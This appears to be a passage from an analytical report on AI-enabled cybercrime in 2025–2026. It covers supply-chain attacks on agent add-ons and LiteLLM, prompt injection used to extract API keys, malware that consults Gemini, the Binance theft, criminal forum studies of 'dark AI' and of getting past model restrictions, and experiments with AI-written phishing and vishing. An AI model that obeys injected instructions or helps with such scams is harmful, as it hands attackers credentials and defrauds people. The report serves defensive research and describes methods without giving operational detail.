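In February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported security risks in add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Google found that some packages posing as add-ons contained hidden code. Because OpenClaw has extensive access to its user's computer, a malicious add-on can copy files or install other programs. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every add-on published there.

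A larger case followed in late March, when the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects. These included Trivy, a tool that looks for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which lets a company's programs use models from several AI providers and therefore often holds keys to all of them. TeamPCP inserted the same password-stealing program into the projects it controlled, collected keys to cloud services and code stores, and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant investigated many break-ins linked to the campaign.

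TeamPCP used the same method against AI software and ordinary software in a single campaign, and made money from both in the usual way. This is good evidence that this was an old kind of attack. Google also calls the tactics "traditional", and adds that attackers have not made a breakthrough in getting past the core security of the leading models. They attack the software around the models instead.

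Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection, which gives an AI system hidden instructions, to extract keys from companies that had built services on LiteLLM. Either method can put the same keys on the same market. Checking where software comes from would help against TeamPCP, but a company with a genuine copy of LiteLLM could still be vulnerable to prompt injection. To limit the damage, it has to restrict which keys and files its AI system can reach.

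### Malware that consults a model

In these attacks, criminals use AI as a tool. Google (2025) announced that attackers were using malware that changes its own code with AI's help, and described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Two of the programs it has since discussed, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, use Gemini to get code or ways to disguise code. In May 2026 Google still called such efforts "often experimental".

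PROMPTSPY, which the security firm ESET discovered, is a program that gives an attacker control of an Android phone. Conventional programs of this kind rely heavily on a person to operate them, because screens differ between phones and a fixed script may tap in the wrong place. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with the next tap or swipe. At first researchers saw it use this ability only to keep itself running. Google then found that the program receives its goal separately, so its operators could probably give it other tasks.

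Some of the malware's most troublesome features need no AI. It covers the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer, so that pressing the button does nothing, and it can record the owner's PIN and enter it later. The model saves the operator time on each phone, so the attack is cheaper, but it also uses a new method.

A criminal who uses a commercial model also risks being cut off, because the model's owner can see the requests. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the program in its official store. But the operators can replace the program's Gemini key remotely, so a steady supply of stolen keys would help it keep working longer.

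Google classified this activity with both MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, a separate catalogue of techniques that involve AI systems. The May report used twelve ATLAS entries. One, for deploying an AI agent, applies to PROMPTSPY. Others, such as opening accounts, have plain equivalents in ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues fitted every action they recorded into ATT&CK, but that result is weak evidence about attacks on AI, which have their own catalogue.

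### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service hold a North Korean group responsible. North Korea denies it.

The attack on Binance took five months, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a company that did not exist. The coding test they gave him contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers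 who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets. They were still taking money almost four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the hack the first large incident on public record in which attackers used a company's own AI tools against it. He argues that the only new element was that the victim had AI. He considers every other step classic and says none of them required an AI model.

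Whether this step counts as a new kind of attack depends on how the attackers used the tool. If they used hidden instructions to make it act against Binance, they exploited a weakness specific to language models. If they only used the access that the second engineer already had, any powerful internal tool might have worked as well. Segal's statement that the tool was "part of" reaching the two developers fits both possibilities.

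It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the tool. They already controlled a computer inside the company and had been patient for months, so they might have found another way to reach the same developers. The $6.3 billion theft therefore involved AI, but AI could have caused anywhere from none to all of the loss. Binance's account of the tool is fairly credible, since admitting that its own software helped the thieves reflects badly on the company.

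The thieves had more trouble getting the money out than stealing it. Greig describes thousands of apparently automated transactions, which mostly converted the stolen coins into Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. By 3 November, according to Constantin, others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

### When victims adopt AI

Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals mostly adapt what legitimate businesses already use, and warn that companies' customer support chatbots are open to prompt injection. If they are right, the AI that companies install may create more opportunities for crime than the AI that criminals use themselves.

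| Case | Did it depend on the victim's use of AI? | Did it depend on the attacker's use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of AI keys | Yes | No |
| Fake reseller (GTG-50021) | Yes, the victims wanted Claude | No |
| Hidden instructions (GTG-50020) | Yes | Perhaps, for the speed |
| TeamPCP's poisoned software | Only in part | Not as far as is known |
| PROMPTSPY | No | Yes |
| Binance | For one step at most | No, in Segal's view |

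The table supports the idea, but any collection of attacks on AI systems would, because such attacks need victims who have AI systems. The eight intrusions in the previous section suggest the opposite. In those cases the attackers' own use of AI mattered most, and most of the victims lost ordinary data through ordinary weaknesses.

Comparing losses would be fairer, but the result depends almost entirely on the Binance theft. If the AI tool was essential to that theft, a victim's adoption of AI contributed to a loss of billions of dollars. If the thieves could have succeeded without it, the remaining cases are serious but involve no comparable sums.

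The economic argument for the idea is more persuasive than the tally. A company that gives an agent access to its files, passwords and payment systems raises v in the formula p·v − c. If many companies install similar agents, the attacker can also spread the cost of developing one set of hidden instructions across them. GTG-50020 seems to have worked this way, moving from one AI company to thirty. Its targets were companies that sell AI, which tend to have more agents and more keys than a typical business. The same attack on thirty hospitals or law firms would be much better evidence that criminals are following AI into the rest of the economy.

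## What criminals say on their own forums

AI companies and investigators know most about the criminals they catch. Researchers can learn about many others by reading the online forums where these criminals swap methods, sell tools, ask for help and complain. If AI had given ordinary criminals new abilities, some would probably boast about it there and others would try to sell the results.

Hughes and colleagues did the broadest study of criminals' forum discussions. They found no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime, and their main advice to governments and industry was "don't panic". Their evidence is much better for some kinds of criminals than for others.

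### Reading 97,895 threads

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from criminal forums and chat channels. Some forums cover hacking in general, while others specialise in hijacked accounts, video game cheating, search-engine fraud or romance scams. The researchers searched for words such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "AI", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

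They read 3,203 of these closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics a sorting program had identified. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The random threads were important because the threads that the language model picked, though longer and more detailed, made the forums look full of people writing software with AI. In the other samples, members mostly used AI for different things, such as filling websites with text.

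Many of the 97,895 threads have little to do with AI, because a single post containing the word "model" was enough to include a thread. The sorting program found 122 topics. The researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI, and these never had more than 100 new threads in a month. That count is too low, because the program could not assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on boards devoted to AI.

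### Why beginners gained little

Forum members who could already program said AI saved them time, often on legitimate jobs or hobbies. One had tried ten scripts from the internet for sorting his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a previously unknown flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

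Beginners got much less out of AI models than skilled users did. To use code from a model, a person has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. Beginners can also buy tested scripts on the same forums or get them for free, and a model that produces faulty code is no improvement on those.

Hughes and colleagues add a social reason. People join these forums partly for company and to be accepted as hackers, and a chatbot can offer neither. Several members complained about AI-written posts because they came to the forum to talk to people.

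Skill earns respect on the forums, so experienced members have reason to say that AI cannot make up for a beginner's lack of it. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a member who argued that AI could not replace malware developers, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. But a beginner who had built something impressive with AI would have had good reason to show it off, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of such successes.

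Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI lowers skill barriers. Rapid7, a security company, mainly examined the products that sellers advertise and what criminals could do with them. Many of its examples involve writing, such as phishing messages, scam scripts and translations, whereas Hughes and colleagues based their finding mostly on programming. Both could be right, since a scammer who writes poor English benefits immediately from a chatbot and doesn't need to check its code.

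### Where AI caught on

AI spread fastest in businesses that already depended on volume. Search-engine fraudsters create websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. They began using language models to write the pages, but many still edited the text by hand because Google penalises poor content. Others sold AI-written e-books. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

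Some of the fraudsters made more web pages because AI had reduced the number of visitors to their existing ones. Google now answers many searches with an AI summary, and some people ask a chatbot instead of searching. Some fraudsters also tried to get chatbots to recommend particular companies, and found their skill at running fake Reddit accounts useful because chatbots draw on what people write there.

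Romance scammers and people who sell sexual chat under a false identity used AI to keep up more conversations at once or to make a few of them more convincing. One member answered messages in a cloned voice and, when a customer demanded proof, held a video call with a false face. He had done this kind of work before, so AI made an existing deception easier and probably more effective.

But forum members also complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance, and that the remaining customers had become suspicious. Some sellers therefore went back to having fewer, more personal conversations and charging more for them. This market fits well with Florêncio and Herley's argument that attackers who all use the same method end up sharing the same victims.

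AI also helped forum members hide their use of bots. Platforms recognise bots by their repetition, so varied text and irregular behaviour make them harder to find. Criminals were already doing this before language models, but it took more effort.

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents running the administrative side of a criminal business, such as managing servers or cashing out. They also found no practical discussion of attacks on AI systems that companies install, apart from some talk of badly made websites written by AI.

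### The trade in "dark AI"

In 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They claimed to have removed the restrictions that stop mainstream models from helping with crime, or to have trained their own models on criminal material. Journalists and security companies wrote a lot about these products, which Hughes and colleagues call "dark AI".

Forum members were curious about unrestricted AI products but seldom reported that they were useful. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. In 2024 the apparent developers of one well-known product complained about its press coverage, saying it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anybody could get similar or better results without it.

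Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 forum threads from the first seven months of 2025. Only six came up more than twice, and WormGPT came up most often, in 13 threads. Experienced members dismissed many of the products as scams or marketing. They also worried that sellers might design the products to steal whatever their customers had stolen.

AI products such as WormGPT are rarer on criminal forums than the publicity suggests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of models without safety restrictions, searched 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved such models. Of those, 20 promoted products like WormGPT, and most of the rest explained how to run an unrestricted model at home.

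Investigators who have examined the products have usually found that they run on someone else's model. Google found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built, self-hosted AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Rapid7 reports that the current versions of WormGPT share no code with the original, which closed in August 2023, and that many pass the customer's request to a model such as xAI's Grok.

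Training a capable AI model costs far more than most criminals could raise, and they can already buy access to a better one than they could build. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by another security company, reports that a subscription to one WormGPT copy cost as little as $15 a month, while a custom-built AI system cost from $1,500 to over $8,000.

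Forum sellers also offer access to mainstream models. Some AI companies give vetted security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions on hacking work. ReliaQuest found a seller who raised the price of such accounts from $140 to $600, citing high demand. One forum member said he had already paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but the interest suggests that these buyers cared more about fewer restrictions than about whether a model was marketed to criminals.

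Some criminals run open-weight models instead. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) counted more than 6,000 models with labels such as "uncensored" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. People had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The downloads are weak evidence of criminal use, since people also want unrestricted models for erotic role-play and legitimate security work.

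Forum members generally found these models slower and less capable than commercial ones. They also found that, by late 2024, tricks for getting around commercial models' restrictions stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards help even when determined people can beat them. ReliaQuest agrees, because a criminal who settles for a weaker model gets less help.

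### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 closely. If the roughly 77,000 added threads are all new, members were starting AI-related threads about four times as fast as before. But the archive may also have gained older threads or new forums, so the real increase could be smaller.

From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and seldom for malware. The language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the same method had overstated the amount of coding in the earlier sample. But a separate count of product names also found that threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, so the change was probably real.

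Beginners still complained that they could not get good results. More skilled members finished projects quickly but found nobody would pay for them. Prices for software services fell, freelance work became scarce, and some fraudsters took low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. If every seller can produce a program in an afternoon, buyers have no reason to pay for a week's work. AI therefore reduced costs, but much of the saving went to customers.

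Members mentioned agents more often than before, mostly for dull maintenance and running bots. They also talked much more about phone farms, collections of real mobile phones that let one person run many accounts. Platforms had started to check which device an account was using, so criminals with plenty of AI-written messages now needed hardware to send them from.

Hughes and colleagues had argued that if AI were really helping criminals, a market in AI tools and expertise would have appeared on the forums, and up to December 2025 they could hardly find one. In 2026, however, they saw members advertising and looking for AI skills, a change that is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings. *AI in the underground*, a review by the security company Sophos, also found more offers to hire or work with AI specialists after 1 January.

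The specialists' abilities are less clear. Sophos did not verify the products it saw, and notes that AI is a selling point. One seller had connected an old hacking tool to Claude and advertised an updated version.

### Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two hypothetical futures, for the least and the most that AI might change. They call the one with less change "Vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. In it, skilled criminals work somewhat faster but use part of the time they save to check the code. Less skilled people enter the business with fragile programs they don't understand. Criminals organise and make money in much the same way as before.

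The more extreme future is the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a term from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, AI agents would do most of a criminal gang's work, and one person could buy the whole operation as a package. People would still maintain the systems and deal with the police and rival gangs, but a small operator could do what now takes a chain of specialists.

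Vibercrime would consist mostly of cheaper attacks, with some wider ones where beginners succeed. The Stand-Alone Complex would be a huge expansion of wider attacks. Neither requires a new method, so the claim about familiar attacks could still hold even in the extreme case, which could do far more damage than a few new exploits.

By the middle of 2026, the researchers had found elements of both Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex, though in more ordinary forms than the names suggest. The forums look closer to Vibercrime, but without the successful beginners. Anthropic's account of one criminal who used an agent to extort at least 17 organisations looks more like the Stand-Alone Complex.

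### AI and the stages of fraud on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied which parts of a fraud criminals connect with AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, between February 2018 and January 2026. They grouped the communities by the stage of fraud their members discuss, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

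| Stage | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution (fraud against banks) | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction (laundering) | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. They averaged 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release and 29 a month afterwards. Nobody mentioned AI in the banking community until May 2024, or in the laundering community until February 2025.

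The banking community mentioned AI three times and the laundering community five times, partly because both communities are small. Outside the hacking community, AI came up in about 0.14% of contributions. At that rate, the banking community would have mentioned it about nine times and the laundering community about 15 times. The actual counts are about a third of that, so members of these communities did discuss AI less than other fraudsters.

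Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their findings "only partially corroborate" the common view that AI lowers barriers throughout cybercrime. Criminals discussed AI where they learn skills, but hardly at all where they take and launder money. This is consistent with cash-out being the bottleneck and AI doing little to relieve it.

Another possible explanation is that launderers could have asked their questions about ChatGPT in the hacking community, since 985 of the 3,478 people who wrote in the laundering community also wrote there. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of little use in the later stages, has not reached them yet, or is something people there avoid discussing in public.

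Their search terms also left out "AI" by itself and DeepSeek, the Chinese model that came second to ChatGPT in Dupont and colleagues' count of mainstream tools. The search therefore missed some discussion of AI, and the 0.30% figure is too low. The difference between stages is more reliable because the same gaps affected all of them, though it would be skewed if launderers used DeepSeek more than other criminals do. The data also end in January 2026, just as coding with Claude was becoming popular elsewhere.

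### What silence on a forum can mean

People often stop talking about a tool once it becomes routine, so fewer posts may not mean less use. Threads about writing articles with AI peaked early in the CrimeBB data and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked and members had less to discuss. Talk of dark AI also declined, but in that case members had largely moved on to discussing how to get around the restrictions on mainstream models. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only by reading the threads. On Dread, AI posts in the hacking community got no more replies than other posts, which suggests that members there already found the subject ordinary.

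Forum members also have reasons to mislead one another. Sellers exaggerate, and people with a profitable method may keep it to themselves. Dupont and colleagues add that some posts probably come from undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their access.

A more serious objection is that skilled criminals may not be on these forums. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it excludes private groups. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, since 73 of their 163 threads came from two elite forums that admit members by invitation or after vetting. They rated about a third of the threads as expert, but still found mostly experiments and doubts. The people posting saw more promise in using AI for scams than for malware.

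But those threads were collected between January and July 2025, and were chosen from 12,707 that a company's AI search tool had returned. The members were also cautious about AI itself, and one advised the others to treat every conversation with a chatbot as if it were taking place in a police investigator's office. People that cautious might not describe their methods on a forum either.

At least some serious attackers were well ahead of what people were discussing on the forums. The criminal who extorted the 17 organisations was using Claude Code in the summer of 2025, within the period that Hughes and colleagues studied, yet they found very little about agents in the forum threads. In May 2026 Google was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale, while forum members were mostly using agents for chores.

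Evidence from forums and from attacks matches more closely on whether the methods are new. Emily Jia, summarising ReliaQuest's review of real incidents and forum posts, concluded that AI was making familiar techniques cheaper and faster but not yet creating new ones.

Forum evidence is strongest on the many people who make small amounts from online crime. Someone who earns $300 a week from AI-written e-books would need about 32 years to make the $500,000 that the extortionist demanded from a single victim. The forums are a good guide to how criminals mainly use AI if that is measured by the number of criminals, but may not be if it is measured by victims' losses, because a few people who never post could cause greater losses than everyone who does.

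## Phishing and scams: experiments and observed operations

Forum members expected more from AI in scams than in malware. Researchers can test this expectation directly by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting who clicks the link, and several teams have done so since 2023. In two of the tests, 54% and 10% of people clicked the link in personalised emails that AI had written. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

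### Emails written for one reader

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people they had recruited in and around universities. The volunteers had given their affiliation and field of work, and thought they had joined a study of targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups.

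| Group | How the email came about | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Expert | People wrote one email for the whole group, using published advice on persuasion | 54% |
| AI | GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, but a person could correct the result | 56% |

AI matched the experts, but with about 25 people in a group, 54% is only 13 or 14 clicks, so a few different decisions would have changed the ranking. The comparison also favours the experts in one way. Their single email offered research work to students of any subject, and nearly everyone in the group was at a university. The same email would have done badly in a town with a more varied population.

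The AI tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and wrote each of them a different email for about four cents. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. The tool makes the attack cheaper for gangs that already research their targets, and it could also let gangs target people they would not have spent 34 minutes on.

AI had quickly become better at phishing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 30–44% of people clicked on emails from GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had written using a set of persuasion rules. In a trial on about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation, reported in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), AI-written phishing that seemed to come from a colleague did at least as well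 as the human-written equivalent.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger test of personalised emails in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which regularly tests its staff with fake phishing emails. Starting with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees, they found public information about 4,010 of them. They used small open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 on their own hardware, as a cautious attacker might. Each email cost less than three cents.

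Among staff who received a personalised AI email, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. The highest click rate, 24.2%, came from 100 emails that a phishing researcher personalised by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among similar people. They conclude that it almost tripled the rate, but they sent the personalised emails only to staff who had public information about them, and most of the generic ones to staff who had none. They also sent generic emails to six small groups, 600 people in total, who did have public information. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of each group clicked, and the factor of 1.7 comes from comparing the personalised emails with the average of nearly 6%.

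About 12% of the staff with little or moderate public information clicked on the emails, compared with about half that share of those with the most. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details, and well-known academics may also be warier of flattering invitations.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds of a worker saying they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so the survey is better evidence of which details seem plausible than of how many people would click.

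Older people are a common target of fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show whether AI made any difference. The gap between the seniors' 11% and the students' 54% also does not show that older people are more careful, because the seniors received messages from a few templates, while the students received emails about their own research.

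Participants' expectations also differed. The Braunschweig staff had just been told to expect a phishing exercise and to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered their click rate. Heiding's students were expecting marketing emails from a study they had joined, which probably raised theirs. None of these tests used a model released in 2026, so they may underestimate what a scammer can now do.

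### Phone calls and long conversations

Spam was cheap to send before AI, but phone scams need someone to talk to each victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is phishing by voice), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4-Turbo to a phone line and a synthetic voice and had it call 240 people. Each person played an employee of an invented company and had invented secrets to protect.

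The AI caller got secrets from 52% of participants, including 77% of those told nothing about the risk and 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The experiment shows that AI can do the job, but it had no human callers for comparison. The secrets were also invented, and people give those away more easily than their own.

Romance scams take much longer. In one kind, called romance-baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then persuades the victim to invest in a fake scheme. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people at building the relationship. In the study, 22 volunteers chatted with two strangers every day for a week. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

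On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the person. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, less practised than real scammers and under far less pressure. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the AI did not have to do the hard work of keeping a stranger interested. Even so, an AI that answers every message has an obvious advantage over a person with other things to do, and a scam worker with dozens of conversations has even less time for each victim.

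### Which jobs AI took over in real scams

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people in the scam industry of Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates hold many of their workers by force in guarded compounds. Most interviewees were low-level workers, and many were survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the repetitive work of finding victims and winning their trust. The remaining 13% included the senior staff who took over to extract the money.

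All 34 insiders who were asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they had used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, improve their style and draft replies from the chat history. Translation let them write to victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, which extends the scam to more victims if the syndicate previously had no speakers of those languages.

Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for automated conversations. In 2025, these syndicates therefore used AI to get more out of each worker. Police raids on the compounds would make automation more competitive by raising the cost of forced labour, as would falling AI prices. Replacing workers with software might harm fewer people in the compounds but create more scam victims.

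In February 2026 OpenAI described two operations that very likely came from Cambodia. The first, which it named "Date Bait", advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia, then charged them for "tasks" that were supposed to lead to a meeting. The second, "False Witness", offered to recover money for fraud victims. It used at least six fake law firms and a website that imitated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime.

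| Job | Date Bait | False Witness | Compounds in the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting victims | AI-written adverts, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining | AI-written posts for the fake firms | Staff, with some trials of AI-written greetings |
| Conversation | A chatbot first, then staff with ChatGPT | Staff with ChatGPT, mostly to translate and to sound like lawyers | Staff with ChatGPT |
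| Proof of identity | AI-made picture of a receptionist | AI-made lawyer's membership card | Face-swapped video calls |
| Websites | Staff, with technical advice from ChatGPT | Fake sites, maker unclear | Built in-house or bought, in one case for just over $200 |
| Final demand | Staff, using AI-written reports on what each victim might still pay | Staff, with messages drafted in ChatGPT | Senior staff |

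Fake adverts, false lawyers and escalating fees are all older than AI. Forging a membership card used to require some skill with design software, and fake investment sites were already cheap to buy. AI saved the most labour in conversation and translation. In Date Bait, it also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff, so the gang could recruit people who shared no language with their managers.

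Date Bait went further than most of the compounds by letting a chatbot handle the first contact. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks targeted adverts mattered more to the scheme's success than AI-written content. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the AI, but the conclusion is plausible, since the chatbot could make money only if the adverts first attracted lonely men with money.

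Anthropic lists a similar case in its September 2026 report, a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. It also found more extensive automation in espionage. GTG-20006, the Russian group that stole the drone makers' mailboxes, used AI workflows to set up its phishing sites, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins, while people mostly stepped in to improve the workflows. The group attacked ministries and embassies using much of the process that Heiding and colleagues had tested on students.

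### Cloned voices, swapped faces and fake sexual images

Text scams fit the definitions fairly easily, but fake voices and pictures are harder to classify because scammers use them to undermine the checks people use to protect themselves.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people. Half the calls used synthetic voices and half used human ones, with the same scripts, "uh"s and pauses. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them judged six of the eight AI recordings to be human and five of the eight human recordings to be AI. The study had only two human speakers, who may have sounded stiff because they were reading aloud, so it is better evidence that people rely on poor clues than that AI voices sound more human than real ones.

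Recognising a synthetic voice matters little when a stranger calls claiming to be from the bank, because a human caller could also be a thief and the safe response is the same. The voice matters only when it is supposed to prove who is calling. Neither this experiment nor the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues used a copy of a voice the listener knew, so they do not show how often a cloned voice would fool a relative.

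In one well-known scam of this kind, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who is in trouble and needs money. Scammers did this without AI by crying, blaming a bad line or letting the grandparent supply the name. A cloned voice at most makes the scam cheaper to run against grandparents who would have believed the caller anyway, but it removes a reasonable defence from those who would have noticed that the voice was wrong. Grandparents can still protect themselves against both versions by hanging up and ringing the grandchild on their usual number.

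Video calls played the same role in romance scams, since a victim could ask to see the person he was talking to. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds routinely used face-swapping software for short "verification" calls, but some also used real people as stand-ins to appear briefly on camera. For a syndicate with a stand-in, face-swapping makes the attack cheaper by saving one person's labour. The forum member who held a video call behind a false face was working on a much smaller scale. He might have lost the customer without the software, so it may have extended the reach of his scam.

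Fake sexual images come closer to being a new kind of attack. In sexual extortion, or "sextortion", a criminal threatens to send intimate pictures of the victim to family, friends or colleagues unless the victim pays. Criminals used to rely mainly on real pictures that victims had sent them or that they had stolen, so people who had never taken such pictures had little to fear. Now a criminal can use an image generator to make a fake one from an ordinary photograph on social media.

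Blackmail with faked intimate pictures is not a new kind of crime by the definition used here, because blackmail is an old offence and people have long been able to forge photographs. It was a new method at first, like voice cloning, and is now mainly a wider attack. The old precautions fail almost completely, because advice not to send intimate pictures does not protect people who never sent any.

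Sextortion also differs from the other two cases because the criminal does not need to deceive the person who pays. The victim knows that the picture is fake but pays because other people might believe it, or because it would be humiliating even if they did not. As fakes become common, people may become more sceptical and the threat may lose some of its force, though this will do little to help a teenager whose classmates have seen the picture.

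Researchers could hardly run a realistic experiment on sextortion, since it would mean threatening people with sexual images of themselves. Experiments therefore help least with the cases where AI may have changed the most for victims.

### From a click to the money

Clicks are easy to count, but a click alone doesn't get the criminal any money. The victim still has to type in a password or agree to a payment, the criminal has to get past any second login check, and the bank has to allow the transfer.

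Heiding and colleagues had no data on these steps, so they borrowed a figure from legitimate marketing, where about 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. They combined this with an industry estimate of $136 for each successful phishing attack, which makes a click worth about $3.20. On these assumptions, a phisher with Russian living costs makes about $95 an hour more with the AI tool than he could in an ordinary job, but slightly less than in an ordinary job with the expert emails. The same model produced their widely quoted estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) later published the click rates and the estimate in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, but it reports the same experiment with 2024 models.

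The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Building the tool would cost about $16,120 in labour, and Heiding and colleagues calculate that the phisher needs about 10,200 recipients to earn this back if 54% of them click. If only 10% click, as in Braunschweig, the same formula gives about 90,000 recipients. If, in addition, only 0.6% of clicks lead to money, the lowest rate they considered, each email earns about 8 cents and costs about 14 cents, so the campaign never breaks even.

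A phishing campaign with a higher click rate can also make less profit. Suppose a gang can write to 1,000 people in Braunschweig, either with AI or by hand, and each click is worth $3.20.

| | Clicks | Takings | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails, three cents each | 100 | $320 | $30 | $290 |
| Handwritten emails, seven minutes each at a Russian wage | 242 | $774 | $638 | $136 |

The human-written emails bring in more than twice as many clicks but less than half the profit. If the recipients were company accountants and each click were worth $20, the gang would make more money with human-written emails. A gang therefore has the most reason to automate when each victim is worth little, and a person may remain the better choice for the richest targets until AI writes as well.

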